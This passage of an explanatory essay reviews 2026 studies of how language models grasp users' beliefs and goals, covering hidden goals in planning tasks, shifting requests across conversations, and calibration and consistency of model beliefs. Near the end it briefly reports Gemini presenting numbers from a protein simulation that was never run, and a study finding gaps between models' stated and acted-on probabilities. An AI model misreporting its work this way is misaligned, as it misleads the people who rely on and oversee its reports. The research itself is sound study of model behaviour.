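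Most of these stories are about third parties, but an assistant mainly needs to understand the person it is talking to. PsyPost's *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* describes a test in which newer models recognised other people's false beliefs 95% of the time but the user's own only 62.6% of the time. If a user said they believed people use 10% of their brains, a model might correctly treat the claim as false but wrongly reply that the user didn't really believe it.

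### Finding goals that the user left out

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tests this more directly. In its example, someone asks a bank's chatbot to pay their rent, assuming it will schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from their current account, leaving them overdrawn.

The researchers turned this kind of misunderstanding into 500 planning problems in five simulated worlds. In each problem, a person wants several things but has told a robot only some of them. A language model receives the stated goals, the true starting situation, the person's mistaken idea of it, and the plan they expect the robot to follow. For example, a person might want block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4 and block 2 in the robot's hand, but mention only the first, leaving clues to the other two in the plan.

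When the researchers told the models to name the person's goals, none asked a question, unsurprisingly, since the prompt called for an answer. In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to ask questions, and a DeepSeek model that knew the true goals played the person. The table shows how often two mid-sized open models found exactly the right set of goals.

| World | Gemma 4 26B, no questions | Gemma 4 26B, with questions | Qwen3.5 27B, no questions | Qwen3.5 27B, with questions |
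|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Making sandwiches | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Delivering packages | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Planetary rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking questions more than tripled Gemma's score in the blocks world but lowered Qwen's score in the other four. One reason is that Qwen became more likely to invent goals. After it asked questions, about 36% of its answers included at least one goal that the person didn't have, up from 11% before.

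The simulated person was partly responsible for the poor results. It sometimes gave wrong answers, and once said that the robot's incomplete list of goals was complete. At other times it listed every goal, which left the model nothing to infer. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well these models would do with a real person, though it does show that asking isn't enough if the model can't use the reply.

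Sikes and Sreedharan also wrote their problems in PDDL, and the person's plan was always as short as possible. This should suit an inverse planner, because every step in such a plan must serve some goal. But they didn't test one, so these low scores don't show that an explicit model would have done better. Some facts also become true as a side effect of pursuing other goals, so even a perfect observer might not be able to tell which facts the person wanted.

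### Requests that change during a conversation

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested stronger models on conversations in which the user's intent changes. They took tasks from existing benchmarks and built a conversation leading up to each one. The simulated user might reveal a detail late, revise one or switch to a related task. For example, someone might ask for a restaurant in New York, add that they are vegan, change the location to Brooklyn, and then ask to book a table.

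By the end of each conversation, the user wants exactly what the original task asked for, and the same automatic check grades the answer. In the main test, each type of change occurred twice. The table gives the share of tasks solved when the whole request came in one message, then the share solved when the request changed during the conversation.

| Model | School maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
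|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% → 80.5% | 80% → 71% | 65% → 57% | 86% → 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% → 82% | 75% → 72% | 51% → 40% | 86% → 84% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5% → 79.5% | 75% → 68% | 55% → 52% | 86% → 72% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5% → 78.5% | 76% → 53% | 36% → 15% | 76% → 76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98% → 82% | 72% → 66% | 49% → 34% | 72% → 0% |

The maths results are the most striking because the test used 200 problems that are easy for all these models. GPT-5.1's score of zero on software repair is less informative because the model tended to use up its allowance of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on exploring the code. With only 50 software tasks, the smaller differences in that column could be due to chance.

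Switching tasks usually lowered scores the most. In maths, GPT-5.5 solved 96% of problems when the user only revealed details late and 97% when the user only revised them, but 87.5% when the user switched tasks twice. Search was an exception, as late details alone reduced the model's score from 65% to 46%. The researchers also asked GPT-5.1 to describe the user's current intent after each turn of the maths conversations. It was right 96% of the time with two revisions, but 82% with two switches.

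Tack and colleagues then restated the user's full and correct intent at every turn. A perfect model of intent would supply the same information, so the result suggests how much such a model could help. On database queries with task switches, the reminder raised GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 75%, recovering about two thirds of the gap to the 80% it scored when the request came in one message. The rest of the gap seems to come from the clutter of earlier requests, though the test had only 100 questions.

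This is good evidence that a frontier model can benefit from an explicit record of what the user wants. It is weaker evidence for Bayesian inference, because the simulated users announced each change with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention". The models had to remember and combine clear statements, whereas Bayes' rule is most useful when the evidence is ambiguous. The benchmark dates from July 2026, and later models may lose less.

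### Equal scores from different beliefs

The tests of hidden and changing intent measure how often a model is right, but two assistants can be right equally often and differ greatly in how confident they are. Suppose each correctly interprets 80% of requests, but one is always 80% sure and the other is always 99% sure. With the kitchen payoffs, the first asks before acting and gets an average payoff of 0.70, while the overconfident one acts without asking and gets 0.60.

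An estimate of intent can improve an assistant's behaviour without being calibrated. In *AURA* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues had a language model score the gap between what a user literally asked and what they probably needed. For example, someone who asks "Where is Lin Wei?" may really want to know whether she is free to talk. The score determined how many facts the assistant could look up, which helped it meet more unstated needs. But the scores' calibration ran in the wrong direction, with a correlation of −0.33, so an assistant couldn't safely treat them as probabilities.

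A model's beliefs can also change between conversations. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related events, first in separate conversations and then in a single one. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would, for a total of 105%. More than half of the cases in separate conversations contained a contradiction, however small, for almost every combination of model and probability rule. In a single conversation, Gemini contradicted itself in only 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30.

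A user's project can span several conversations, and an assistant's estimate of the goal might change between them without any new evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* found that a model's beliefs drifted even within a conversation when it answered the same question repeatedly, although they eventually settled. Filbry and colleagues doubt strict Bayesian programs, but they still recommend keeping an explicit belief state, both because of this inconsistency and because people could inspect it.

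Inspection is only useful if the stated beliefs are the ones that guide the model's actions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compared the probabilities that models state with those that their decisions imply. The two didn't match exactly, though the differences were small for the strongest models. Reading a model's reasoning isn't a complete safeguard either. In its account of the protein simulation, Gemini set up the problem correctly and named the right method, but it reported numbers from a simulation that was never run.

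The people in the intent tests were simulated too, by scripts or, in the planning problems, by another language model. The tests therefore can't measure how often a deployed assistant misreads a request or asks a needless question. Developers could learn some of this from users' corrections, but those wouldn't include mistakes that users didn't notice.
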